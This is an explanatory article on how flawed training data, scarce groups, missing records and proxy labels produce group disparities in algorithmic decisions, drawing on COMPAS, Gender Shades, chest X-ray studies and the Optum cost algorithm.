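# How flawed training data distorts algorithmic decisions, and whether the source of discrimination can be isolated

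## What is the training data of a decision system, and how is discrimination measured?

An algorithmic decision system is software that scores people to help an institution make decisions about them, such as whether to lend them money, whether to interview them for a job, or whether they wait for trial at home or in jail. In many modern systems, a program works out the scoring rule from past cases instead of a person writing it. These cases are the training data, and each one combines facts about a person with a recorded outcome. The resulting rule is called the model.

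The worry that such software treats some groups worse than others predates the current wave of AI. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided the causes into bias that a computer system takes over from society, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that appears only once people use the system. Since then, most of the blame has fallen on the data, under the slogan "bias in, bias out". Abeba Birhane, who recounts this history in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026), counts the idea that data are the only cause among the field's myths.

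### From old records to a decision

Before a woman applies to a bank for a loan, somebody at the bank has already decided which past borrowers its system will learn from. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows an imaginary loan-approval system through its whole life, and the steps it describes fit her bank well.

The team first picks a population. It could be everyone in the state, everyone who has applied for a loan before, or everyone with a credit card, and each choice leaves different people out. Then the team picks what to record. Inputs such as income, occupation, debts and number of credit cards are called variables (or features). The team also records whether the borrower paid back an earlier loan. This is the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict.

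The team then cleans the data, filling gaps in people's credit histories with estimates and perhaps grouping narrow medical specialities together as "physician". With records on 1,000 people, the team might train the model on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of it and hold back 300 for a final test. During training, the program adjusts the model until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels on average, so the model can still do badly on a small group.

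Once the model is trained, it takes a new applicant's variables and returns a score, such as a 12% risk of default. The bank then needs a threshold to turn the score into a decision. With the same data and model, she is refused if the bank rejects everyone above 10%, but gets the loan if the cutoff is 15%. A loan officer may also overrule the score, or trust it too much. If the bank lends to her, her repayments become another record for training the next model.

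Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex or nationality, on which the law forbids discrimination. A bank can easily delete them from the file, but this has limited effect because other variables, called proxy variables, carry much of the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the usual example of a borrower's ZIP code, which reveals a lot about race where housing is segregated.

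### What can be wrong with the records

Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm and classify them by the stage at which they arise. Three concern the data: historical bias, representation bias and measurement bias. The usual complaints about training data fit under these three headings, though not all equally well.

- Unrepresentative data leave out or undercount some of the people whom the model will later score (representation bias).
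- Incomplete data lack entries for some people, and the team's guesses then become variables (closest to measurement bias).
- Mislabelled data record the wrong outcome, or a poor stand-in for the right one, such as an arrest for a crime (measurement bias).
- Data shaped by past discrimination may describe quite correctly what unfair treatment did to people (historical bias).
- Outdated data describe a population that has since changed, as a 30-year-old sample of Boston would (representation bias again).

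The other four sources lie outside the training data. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same variable means different things. Learning bias comes from a training objective that widens gaps between groups. Evaluation bias comes from test data that do not represent the people the system will be used on. Deployment bias comes from using a score for a purpose it was not designed for, such as when a court uses a forecast of reoffending to set the length of a sentence.

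Distinguishing these sources of bias matters because a fix for one may not work for another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a hypothetical example of two colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses too many in women. The data included too few women, so adding records of more female patients improves the model. The other builds a model to rate job applicants, finds that it rates women lower, and also adds more women to the data. This changes nothing, because the labels came from human raters who rated women lower, and adding more of their ratings could not help.

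Suresh and Guttag define historical bias, one of the seven, as harm that arises even when the team has measured and sampled perfectly. Their example is software that learns to represent words as numbers from huge amounts of text, and associates "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men because the text does. Lending is another example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the average Black American has less wealth and income than the average white American. A bank with accurate figures and no record of race will still tend to score Black applicants lower. To the extent that earlier discrimination produced the wealth gap, lending based on accurate scores extends its effects to who gets credit. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice and considers it a reason against the decision, though one that other reasons can outweigh.

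### Measuring a disparity

A group disparity is a measured difference between groups in errors or in decisions. There are many ways to measure one. Suppose the bank's model flags likely defaulters, so a "positive" case is somebody who defaults.

A group's base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in that group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, such as borrowers who would repay but are predicted to default. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed rates, so that about 30% of people with a score of 30% have the outcome. When calibration is used as a test of fairness, it must hold within each group. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better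 than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUC does not depend on the decision threshold, two groups can have the same AUC but very different false positive rates.

Even a good model usually cannot equalise all of these measures at once, as a small example can show. Two groups each have 100 applicants, with 50 future defaulters in group A and 20 in group B. The model catches 80% of the defaulters in each group, and 80% of its flags are correct in each group, so it appears to treat the groups equally on these two measures.

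| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future defaulters | 50 | 20 |
| Future good payers | 50 | 80 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

A good payer in group A runs four times the risk of a wrongful flag. Group A has more defaulters, so catching the same share of them takes more flags. The same proportion of bad flags then means 10 mistakes instead of 4, and those 10 fall on only 50 good payers. (People often get the denominator wrong. The 4 wrong flags in group B are 20% of all flags in that group, but the false positive rate compares them with the 80 good payers.)

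The bank could require equal false positive rates. Raising group B's rate to 20% would mean wrongly flagging 16 of its good payers. With 16 correct flags as well, only half of group B's flags would be right, compared with 80% of group A's. Alternatively, the bank could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of its flags correct, but it would then catch only 10 of the group's 50 defaulters, down from 40.

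Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation into one formula. Write p for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flags that are correct, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the model's flags are never wrong.

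Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They required scores to be calibrated within each group. They also required both groups to have the same average score, x, among people who have the predicted outcome, and the same average score, y, among people who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). The result also applies to scores assigned by a person, such as a loan officer or a judge.

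### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score from the company Northpointe that American courts use when they decide on bail, sentencing or parole. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire that does not ask about race. *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues for the news organisation ProPublica, accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. It opened with two petty thefts in Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman who had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend scored 8. A 41-year-old white man who was caught shoplifting tools and had armed robberies on his record scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for a new theft.

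ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. The counts below come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any medium or high score as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending, as recorded | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
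| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its case on the two middle rows. Northpointe pointed to the last row, where the groups are nearly equal, and other critics showed that the scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups. The score also performed about the same for both groups on ProPublica's own ranking measure, which is closely related to AUC. It put a pair of defendants in the right order only 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants.

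Both sides had calculated correctly. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, no imperfect score could have met both sides' standards. Chouldechova's formula shows how much the base rates matter. Combining the white defendants' PPV and false negative rate with the Black defendants' base rate gives a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. The actual rate for Black defendants was higher still, at 45%, because COMPAS caught a larger share of Black reoffenders and produced more false positives as a result. Chouldechova calculated that, with equally reliable flags, matching the white false positive rate would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She also found that longer criminal records did not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants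 after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Matias Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that ProPublica's audit had applied its two-year cut-off wrongly and so kept too many reoffenders in the data. The correct overall rate of reoffending was 36.2%, not 45.1%. The mistake inflates the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, but ProPublica's main finding still holds because the error rates barely change. Each error rate is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders, so having too many reoffenders does not change the proportions within either group.

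More fundamentally, the label itself is open to doubt, because "reoffending" in these tables means a new arrest. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police clear 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in the other, the base rates of 51% and 39% are distorted, and so is every measure in the table. The proofs derive the consequences of unequal base rates but cannot establish that the recorded rates are accurate.

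### Disparity, unlawful discrimination and injustice

Much of the quarrel was about the meaning of the word "bias". Statisticians use it to mean systematic error, as opposed to random error that evens out, as Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST. American courts use the word for disparate treatment (roughly, treating someone worse because of a protected attribute) or disparate impact (roughly, harming a group through a neutral-looking rule), and they have no uniform test for either. A measured disparity is a number, unlawful discrimination is a legal finding, and injustice is a moral judgement. People often infer one from another, but they shouldn't, because each can occur without the others.

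In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden uses an example to show that error rates can differ between groups without injustice. Everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin above 0.5. Room A has 12 coins marked 0.75 and 8 marked 0.125, while room B has 10 marked 0.6 and 10 marked 0.4. Half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Nobody has wronged the people in room B, whose coins are harder to predict because their chances are closer to 0.5. Of the eleven statistical tests of fairness that Hedden examines, the program meets only calibration within groups.

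The example shows that unequal error rates are not unfair by definition. Hedden admits that it shows less about COMPAS, since rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land. Calibration has also been criticized. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu argues that everyone belongs to many groups at once, and that an imperfect score calibrated for Black and white people will be miscalibrated for some other division of the same people. Neither error rates nor calibration measures how much harm an error does. A high false positive rate among Black defendants looks unfair if a flag means jail, and much less so if it means an offer of help.

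A decision can also be unjust but legal. The bank that scores people accurately on wealth may be passing on the effects of past discrimination, and American law permits much of this. And a company can break the law without any disparity between groups. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a hiring test on which disabled applicants do as well as everyone else on average. The test may still unlawfully screen out one applicant who fails it because of a disability.

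## What happens when a group is scarce or poorly recorded in the data?

Because training minimises the average error, a small group has little effect on what the model learns. If the group makes up 10% of the past cases, a rule that is wrong about every one of its members lowers overall accuracy by only 10 percentage points. So when two groups need different rules and the model can learn only one, it tends to learn the rule that fits the larger group.

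Suppose a bank has records on 900 borrowers from group A and 100 from group B. It knows one thing about each of them, a yes-or-no variable x, and half of each group has x = 1. Borrowers with x = 1 are more likely to repay than those with x = 0 in group A, but less likely in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with x = 1 | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Of these, repaid | 405 (90%) | 15 (30%) | 420 (84%) |
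| Borrowers with x = 0 | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Of these, repaid | 90 (20%) | 35 (70%) | 125 (25%) |

A model that is not given group membership can use only the last column. It predicts repayment for x = 1 and default for x = 0. That is right for 765 of the 900 people in group A (85%) but only 30 of the 100 in group B, where coin flips would be right for about half. The bank may not notice, because the model is right 79.5% of the time overall.

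Collecting more records from group B does not solve the problem here. With 900 borrowers from each group, 60% of the people with x = 1 and 45% of those with x = 0 would have repaid. Both figures are on the same side of 50% as before, so the rule stays the same and is still wrong for 70% of group B. The rule does not change until group B makes up 60% of the data. Once group B passes two-thirds, the rule works for that group but is right for only 15% of group A. No mix of the two groups produces a shared rule that works for both. A separate rule for group B, which predicts repayment for x = 0, is right for 70% of the group, and the original 100 records are enough to find it.

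Scarcity can also cause errors by chance, because a small sample may not be representative. Suppose the bank learns a separate rule for group B, but from only 10 people, five with each value of x. Only 30% of group B borrowers with x = 1 repay, but there is a 16% chance that three or more of the five in the sample did. The risk is the same for x = 0, so the bank has a 30% chance of getting the rule backwards for at least one value of x. With 100 people, that chance is below 1%. Scarcity is a different fault from a shared rule, because more records from group B would fix it but would not help a model that has to treat both groups alike.

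### Experiments that change a group's share

When a model performs worse on a scarce group, it is hard to tell from that gap alone whether scarcity caused it. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a model that read X-rays did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were under-represented in the data. But older patients might also be harder to diagnose. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change a group's share of the data while keeping the rest as similar as possible.

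Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 diseases. They trained neural networks on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were of women, then tested the networks on men and women separately. The male and female sets contained equal numbers of cases of each disease, so differences in how common the diseases were could not explain the results. The team repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits of the data.

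Networks trained on images of one sex consistently had a lower AUC on the other. Even when the minority sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with an evenly balanced set. The balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set made up entirely of that sex. Larrazabal and colleagues saw the same tendency with three network designs and in CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays.

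Both collections have defects, however. Some patients in the NIH data have a single image and one has 184. Software generated the labels from radiologists' reports, and such software could label a patient healthy when the report said "no change from previous". In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) therefore reran the comparison with one image per patient, choosing one with a disease label if available.

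The share of women in the training data still mattered, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain every gap. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), networks trained on the NIH data did better on men even when all the training images came from women. In CheXpert, networks did better on women. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, to test some researchers' suspicion that breast tissue obscures the lungs, did not close the gaps. Weng and colleagues also trained networks for pneumothorax on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the network was trained on. This suggests that much of the gap came from the test images or their labels, in which case no change to the training data would have removed that part.

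Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) challenge the importance of balance more strongly in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They first trained networks on mixed data, then continued training on sets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The table shows roughly how much a group's AUC rose over the full range when the whole network was retrained.

| What the researchers varied | Chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs) | Skin lesions (malignant or benign) |
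|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Age | 0.003 | 0.044 |
| Portable or fixed X-ray scanner | 0.016 | – |
| Source of the skin images | – | 0.077 |

For chest X-rays, a second round of training without women barely reduced the networks' performance on women. This result is compatible with that of Larrazabal and colleagues, because their networks had learned from everyday photographs before they saw a chest X-ray, while the networks of Alloula and colleagues had already seen X-rays of both sexes. A hospital that adapts an existing medical model is closer to the second case, which suggests that it may gain more from balancing its training data by scanner than by sex.

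A group's share of the data can matter in one task and not in another. Alloula and colleagues illustrate why with a network that sorted handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into odd and even. Leaving out one colour in the second round of training hardly affected accuracy on that colour, because colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is odd. Leaving out the digits below 5 made the network much worse at classifying them.

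The same idea can apply to people. A network turns each image into a list of numbers before classifying it. If sick men and sick women get similar lists, and healthy men and healthy women do too, the network can use images of men to learn how to classify images of women. The researchers measured the difference between groups with the total variation distance, which runs from 0 (the two groups' lists have the same distribution) to 1 (the distributions do not overlap).

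They also proved a limit for the case where only the network's last layer is retrained. Suppose the distance is at most ε among people with the same label, and two versions of the network learn from different mixtures of the groups. The accuracy of the two versions on one group then differs by at most

2ε + the difference in their overall accuracy.

The proof is short when the outcome is equally common in both groups. Each version's accuracy on the group is within ε of its overall accuracy, so the gap between the two versions on the group can exceed their overall gap by at most 2ε. The proof no longer applied when Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, but groups that were further apart still tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, so distance predicts this sensitivity much better in some settings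 than in others.

In skin lesion classification too, a gap between groups can persist whatever the mixture of training data. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained networks on seven mixtures of male and female patients. With mostly male data, the standard network did better on men, while with balanced or mostly female data it did about equally well on both sexes. By contrast, AUC was highest for patients up to 50 and lowest for those over 80, whether the training patients were mostly young, evenly spread in age or mostly old. In the oldest mixture, people over 80 supplied 35% of the images and people up to 50 only 5%. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of cancer. They ran no significance tests, so their smaller differences may be chance. They also point to a commercial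 system trained on over 150,000 images, mostly of men, that showed no significant sex gap. A large enough dataset may contain plenty of women even when they are a minority.

Most of these experiments relied mainly on AUC, which can miss errors that appear once a hospital sets a threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, each with one threshold for all patients. At the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a statistically significant race gap in AUC, but false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. In the median model, the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

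Lotfinia and colleagues then trained new image-reading networks, some of them on equal numbers of X-rays from five racial categories, and found the same pattern. Balancing the data at that stage did not remove the gap in false alarms, but this was only a partial test because the final step of training still used unbalanced data. The study could also easily have missed smaller race gaps in AUC, because at the first hospital a typical gap had to reach about 0.08 to count as significant.

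### Gender Shades

The most famous case of under-representation comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, that classified people in photographs as male or female. The study did not experiment with training. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, sorted by sex and skin type. The highest error rate for any of the programs was 34.7% on darker-skinned women and 0.8% on lighter-skinned men.

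Existing tests could easily hide such a gap. Buolamwini and Gebru found that, in two public sets of faces used to test this kind of software, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%. A program that was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everybody else would be 97.7% accurate on a test set where darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the people. It would be 92% accurate on the parliamentary portraits, where they are 21.3%.

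*Gender Shades* does not show that unrepresentative training data caused the errors, though people often cite it as proof and may well be right about the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the programs' outputs and did not inspect the companies' training data. The sets of faces they found to be skewed were used for testing. Another possible cause they mention is that default camera settings favour lighter skin, which may leave darker faces poorly exposed. A company could add thousands of badly exposed portraits to its training data and still have a program that performs poorly on them.

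The three companies soon released new versions that made fewer errors on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini (2019), found that two companies the first audit had not covered did much worse. Amazon's program was wrong about 8.66% of all faces and 31.37% of those of darker-skinned women. For Kairos's program, the figures were 6.60% and 22.50%. All these numbers measure errors that products from the late 2010s made in guessing someone's sex, a different task from the face searches that police run to identify a suspect. They don't show the error rates of face software in 2026.

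### Records with gaps

A group can also have many members in the data but little recorded about each of them. In *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022) examined the health records of 522,105 primary care patients at University of Utah Health and NYU Langone Health. They wanted to know how these records would affect an algorithm that identifies patients whose relatives' cancers suggest an inherited risk, so that a clinic can offer them a genetic evaluation. The algorithm needs a record of which relative had cancer, what type it was and how old the relative was at the time.

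| Patients with a family history of cancer on record | Utah | New York |
|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 34% |
| Black | 17% | 24% |
| English-speaking | 40% | 31% |
| Spanish-speaking | 18% | 15% |
| Women | 43% | 35% |
| Men | 31% | 23% |

Some of these differences could be real, since cancer may be less common in some groups' families. But the groups also differed in how often their records held any family history, for any disease. In Utah, 71% of White patients had some, compared with 54% of Black patients. The entries were also less detailed for some groups. Utah's cancer entries named the relative 17% of the time for English speakers and 9% for Spanish speakers. Hardly any entries for any group gave the relative's age at diagnosis.

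The algorithm flagged 7,340 patients in Utah and 21,913 in New York. White patients, women and English speakers made up a larger share of those flagged than of all patients. Chavez-Yenter and colleagues could not establish why entries were missing, and their figures do not show how many of the other patients should have been flagged. Still, the likely remedy is to ask the existing patients about their relatives, which could help a good deal. Adding another 10,000 Spanish-speaking patients would achieve little if their records were just as empty.

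The simplest way for software to handle a missing entry is to read it as "no". Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients in each group have a family history that qualifies them for genetic evaluation, and that this history is recorded at Utah's rates for any family history, 71% for White patients and 54% for Black patients. The software then finds 35 of the 50 White patients and 27 of the 50 Black patients. Its false negative rates are 30% and 46%, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. If the hospital later uses these results as labels for a new model, Black patients will seem to need genetic evaluation less often than White patients.

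Another common method is to replace missing values with the average. Suppose incomes average $50,000 in group A and $30,000 in group B. A bank knows the incomes of 855 of its 900 borrowers in group A but only 60 of its 100 in group B, and the gaps within each group are random. The known incomes average about $48,700, so the software assigns this figure to the 40 people in group B whose incomes are missing, although they earn about $18,700 less on average. The bank will underestimate their risk and may lend them more than they can repay. If group B were the richer group, the same method would underestimate its missing incomes, and the bank might turn those people away.

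Using each group's own average would correct this error, but all 40 people would still have the same income on file, whether they earn $10,000 or $80,000. The model then has one fewer way to tell good borrowers in group B from bad ones. Banks have similar trouble with thin credit files, which contain little borrowing history.

A more careful team adds a variable that marks the value as missing, so that the model can treat a blank differently from a "no". Chavez-Yenter and colleagues cite a review in which only 54% of studies that built prediction models dealt with missing data in health records at all. But in Utah, such a marker is also a proxy for race and language, because a patient with no family history on file is more likely than average to be Black or to speak Spanish.

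## What happens when the recorded outcome is wrong?

A model can partly make up for a gap in a patient's family history by using other variables, but they can't make up for a wrong label in the same way, because the model is trained to reproduce that label.

A recorded outcome, or label, can be flawed in three ways. The errors may be random and affect everyone alike, as when a clerk hits the wrong key. They may affect one group more often, as when doctors miss a disease more often in women than in men. Or every record may be correct but measure something other than what the institution cares about, as when a hospital wants to know who is ill but has figures for what each patient's care cost. An outcome used in place of another in this way is called a proxy label.

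### How recording errors change a group's rate

Let p be the share of a group who truly have the outcome. Let s be the share of those cases that the records show, and f the share of everybody else whom the records wrongly show as cases. Then

recorded rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A and 20% of group B, and the records wrongly show it in 5% of the healthy people in each. If doctors record 90% of the cases in group A, its recorded rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%. If they record only 50% of the cases in group B, its recorded rate is 14%. A model that accurately predicts these records will rank group A as sicker. If the hospital uses the scores to allocate places in a treatment programme, group B will get too few. Someone in group B would need a true risk of about 38% to get the same 22% score as someone in group A with a true risk of 20%.

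Random errors do less harm. Suppose every patient who has the outcome has a 90% chance of it being recorded, and every patient who doesn't has a 5% chance of it being recorded by mistake. True risks of 10% and 40% then become recorded risks of 13.5% and 39%. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order, so the hospital still picks the right patients if it has enough data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that when the errors are independent noise, giving the model more information generally improves its predictions of the true outcome. With systematic errors, extra information can improve the model's predictions of the recorded outcome while making its predictions of the true outcome worse.

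### Experiments that corrupt the labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately corrupted labels to see how much label errors matter. In each of eight prediction tasks, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, then tested the model on unaltered data. A positive label meant an outcome that tends to bring better treatment, such as a high income or a disease that a doctor should treat. In separate runs, they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether.

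The table shows four of the tasks. The gaps are in percentage points, and a larger gap means the model missed more true positives in the disadvantaged group than in the other. The last column is the AUC of a second model that predicted people's group from the other variables.

| Task | Gap with original data | Gap with the group removed | Gap with 20% of positives flipped | Gap with all positives flipped | AUC for guessing the group |
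|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS data, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

In the income data, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels did as much damage as removing every woman. In the COMPAS and employment data, even flipping all of them had no statistically significant effect on the gap. The last column suggests this is because a model can treat two groups differently only if its variables help to tell them apart. When the variables barely help, the false labels lower the scores of both groups, which keeps the gap small but makes the predictions worse for everyone.

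Ceccon and colleagues also compared leaving the group out with including it when 20% of its positive labels were wrong. Leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight tasks, but the difference was larger than its standard deviation in only one of those six. These results are a good reason to check a group's labels before collecting more records from it, but not to exclude anyone.

### Predicting cost in place of need

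The best-documented proxy label comes from American health care. Many health systems use software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outsiders, they had the product's inputs, scores and label, along with data on the patients' later health. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

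The model used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and hypertension among Black patients. Yet the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

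Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, although everyone in the sample had insurance. The hospital system spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate the needs of people on whom the system spends less for the same level of illness.

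To see how this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

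The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health during the year, which a model has to predict in advance. People often mistake it for what a better label would achieve, and *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes it that way. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on other labels, the Black share changed by less. The table covers the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

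| Label used for training | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The researchers trained all three models in the same way and left race out of each, so the differences come from the label. The patients selected using the new labels account for less of the hospital's spending, so a health system that mainly wants to save money could defend the cost label. Even then, total cost is a doubtful choice, because these programmes work mostly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on primary care. Avoidable cost would fit the aim of saving money better.

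### What is known of such tools since

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

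In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. They told the company to stop using it or produce evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth welcomed the study's confirmation that the model was "highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but the problem was that it used cost to stand in for patients' health needs.

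UnitedHealth added that the score was only one input and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. At the hospital in the study, doctors had little effect on the proportion of enrolled patients who were Black. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised their share to 26.9%.

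Two years later, in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) reported finding the same fault in other settings. In their work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, they had seen badly chosen labels far more often than models that failed because of unrepresentative data. However, they were looking for this fault and gave no counts, so we can't tell from their report how many health systems were still ranking patients by cost in 2021, or how many do in 2026.

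### Past judgements as labels

Developers of hiring algorithms often use an employer's past hiring decisions and managers' ratings as labels, because the employer has no record of how well every applicant would have done in the job. The labels then include any prejudice in those judgements.

The usual example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. The public account comes largely from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources. From 2014, an Amazon team built 500 models to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in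 "women's chess club captain". They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on the résumés of male engineers. Amazon made the models neutral to particular terms but could not be sure that other terms would not have the same effect. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Prejudiced recruiters' decisions may have taught the software to reject women, as people usually say, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) still treats biased data as the likely cause. But Dastin does not say what the label was, and gives no error rates and no size for the penalty. If the models learned to look for résumés like those of past applicants, a word that was rare in those résumés could count against a woman even if no recruiter had ever underrated one. It is also unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired. Amazon said its recruiters never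 used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random.

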